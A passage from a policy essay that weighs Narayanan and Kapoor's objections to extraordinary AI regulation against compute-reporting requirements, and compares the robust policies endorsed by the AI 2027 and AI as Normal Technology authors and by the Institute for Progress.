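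Narayanan and Kapoor also think successful restrictions would be harmful. If many products relied on the same few models, attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access they need for serious safety work. And if someone stole the weights, a country that relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sums up the objection as nonproliferation's dependence on a single chokepoint.

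This is a serious argument against a training cap, and the treaty's own supporters agree with much of it when they discuss how long compute limits would last. It is weaker against reporting, because giving an official a list of large clusters doesn't stop anyone from training or publishing a model. The list may also help people who favour resilience, since a hospital warned early about a new hacking ability can repair its systems.

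Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is close to choosing policies with low regret. They object to calculating expected benefits because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. That objection applies to the earlier example, in which a government put the chance of danger at 30%, but not to comparing regrets, which requires no probabilities. Comparing regrets still requires estimates of how good or bad each result would be, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments may not even know whether some policies help or hurt.

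Their examples of "no regret" policies include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protections. Compute reporting is not on the list, but it fits some of their criteria, because they want governments to make gathering evidence a major goal and to avoid restricting people's freedom on the basis of disputed beliefs.

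They would probably ask for other evidence first. They say strikingly little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and compute reports can't supply that knowledge. This is their most serious objection to reporting, since an expert who spends a week on compute figures isn't investigating attacks. Hooker is similarly concerned about the shortage of technical staff in government, and Cohere worries that thresholds will draw safety teams away from present harms. The objection is strongest for a small agency like the European AI Office, which already has more models to examine than its evaluation unit can handle. It is weaker for the American survey of 2024, which asked a few companies for figures they already had.

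Downes, in a short commentary, quotes three further complaints by Kapoor about "extraordinary" intervention. Such intervention tends to restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The first two complaints would apply to a ban on large training runs, and the third might. A reporting law passed by a legislature in the ordinary way largely avoids all three. The complaint about process applies more strongly to Biden's order, because he relied on the Defense Production Act and, for cloud companies, on a declared national emergency.

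### What people with opposed forecasts agree on

If compute reporting is worth having under any forecast, people with very different forecasts should be willing to support it. A joint statement from November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial test. It brought together two groups that had published rival accounts of the future that April. The three participants from *AI 2027* gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

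AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Because the two sides disagree on these points, the policies they share are fairly good candidates for robust ones. The table compares their shared list with Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples and with the Institute for Progress's low-regret recommendations.

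| Policy | Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" examples | Joint statement | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency from leading developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information about safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on how companies use compute | No | No | Yes, but voluntary |

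The signatories support "reporting", by which they mean developers explaining how and why they believe their systems are safe. They also want independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. Neither proposal requires developers to disclose their compute or depends on a compute threshold, although a legislature would still have to decide which developers count as leading ones.

The signatories may still support compute reporting even though the statement doesn't list it. The statement is a short list of broad aims, and people can agree on "transparency" more easily than on a specific reporting requirement. Two of those aims could well lead to compute reports. The signatories want governments to be able to track developments in the AI industry, and they agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, especially if a company had automated its own research. Compute records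 broken down by use could reveal a large shift towards automated research before a new model appeared.

Those records would probably differ in value under the two views. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will accelerate progress dramatically, so evidence that such research had begun would be urgent under that view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other outside limits to slow that progress, so they might learn more from records of how businesses and attackers use AI.

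So far, the more demanding proposals have come mainly from people who take fast progress seriously. AI Futures Project, to which all three *AI 2027* signatories belong, wants companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to published safety research. The joint statement contains no comparable proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor might find it easier to accept a narrower version, in which large developers would report their total compute confidentially once a year, with inference divided by type of customer. This would give both groups some of the evidence they want, but neither has endorsed it.
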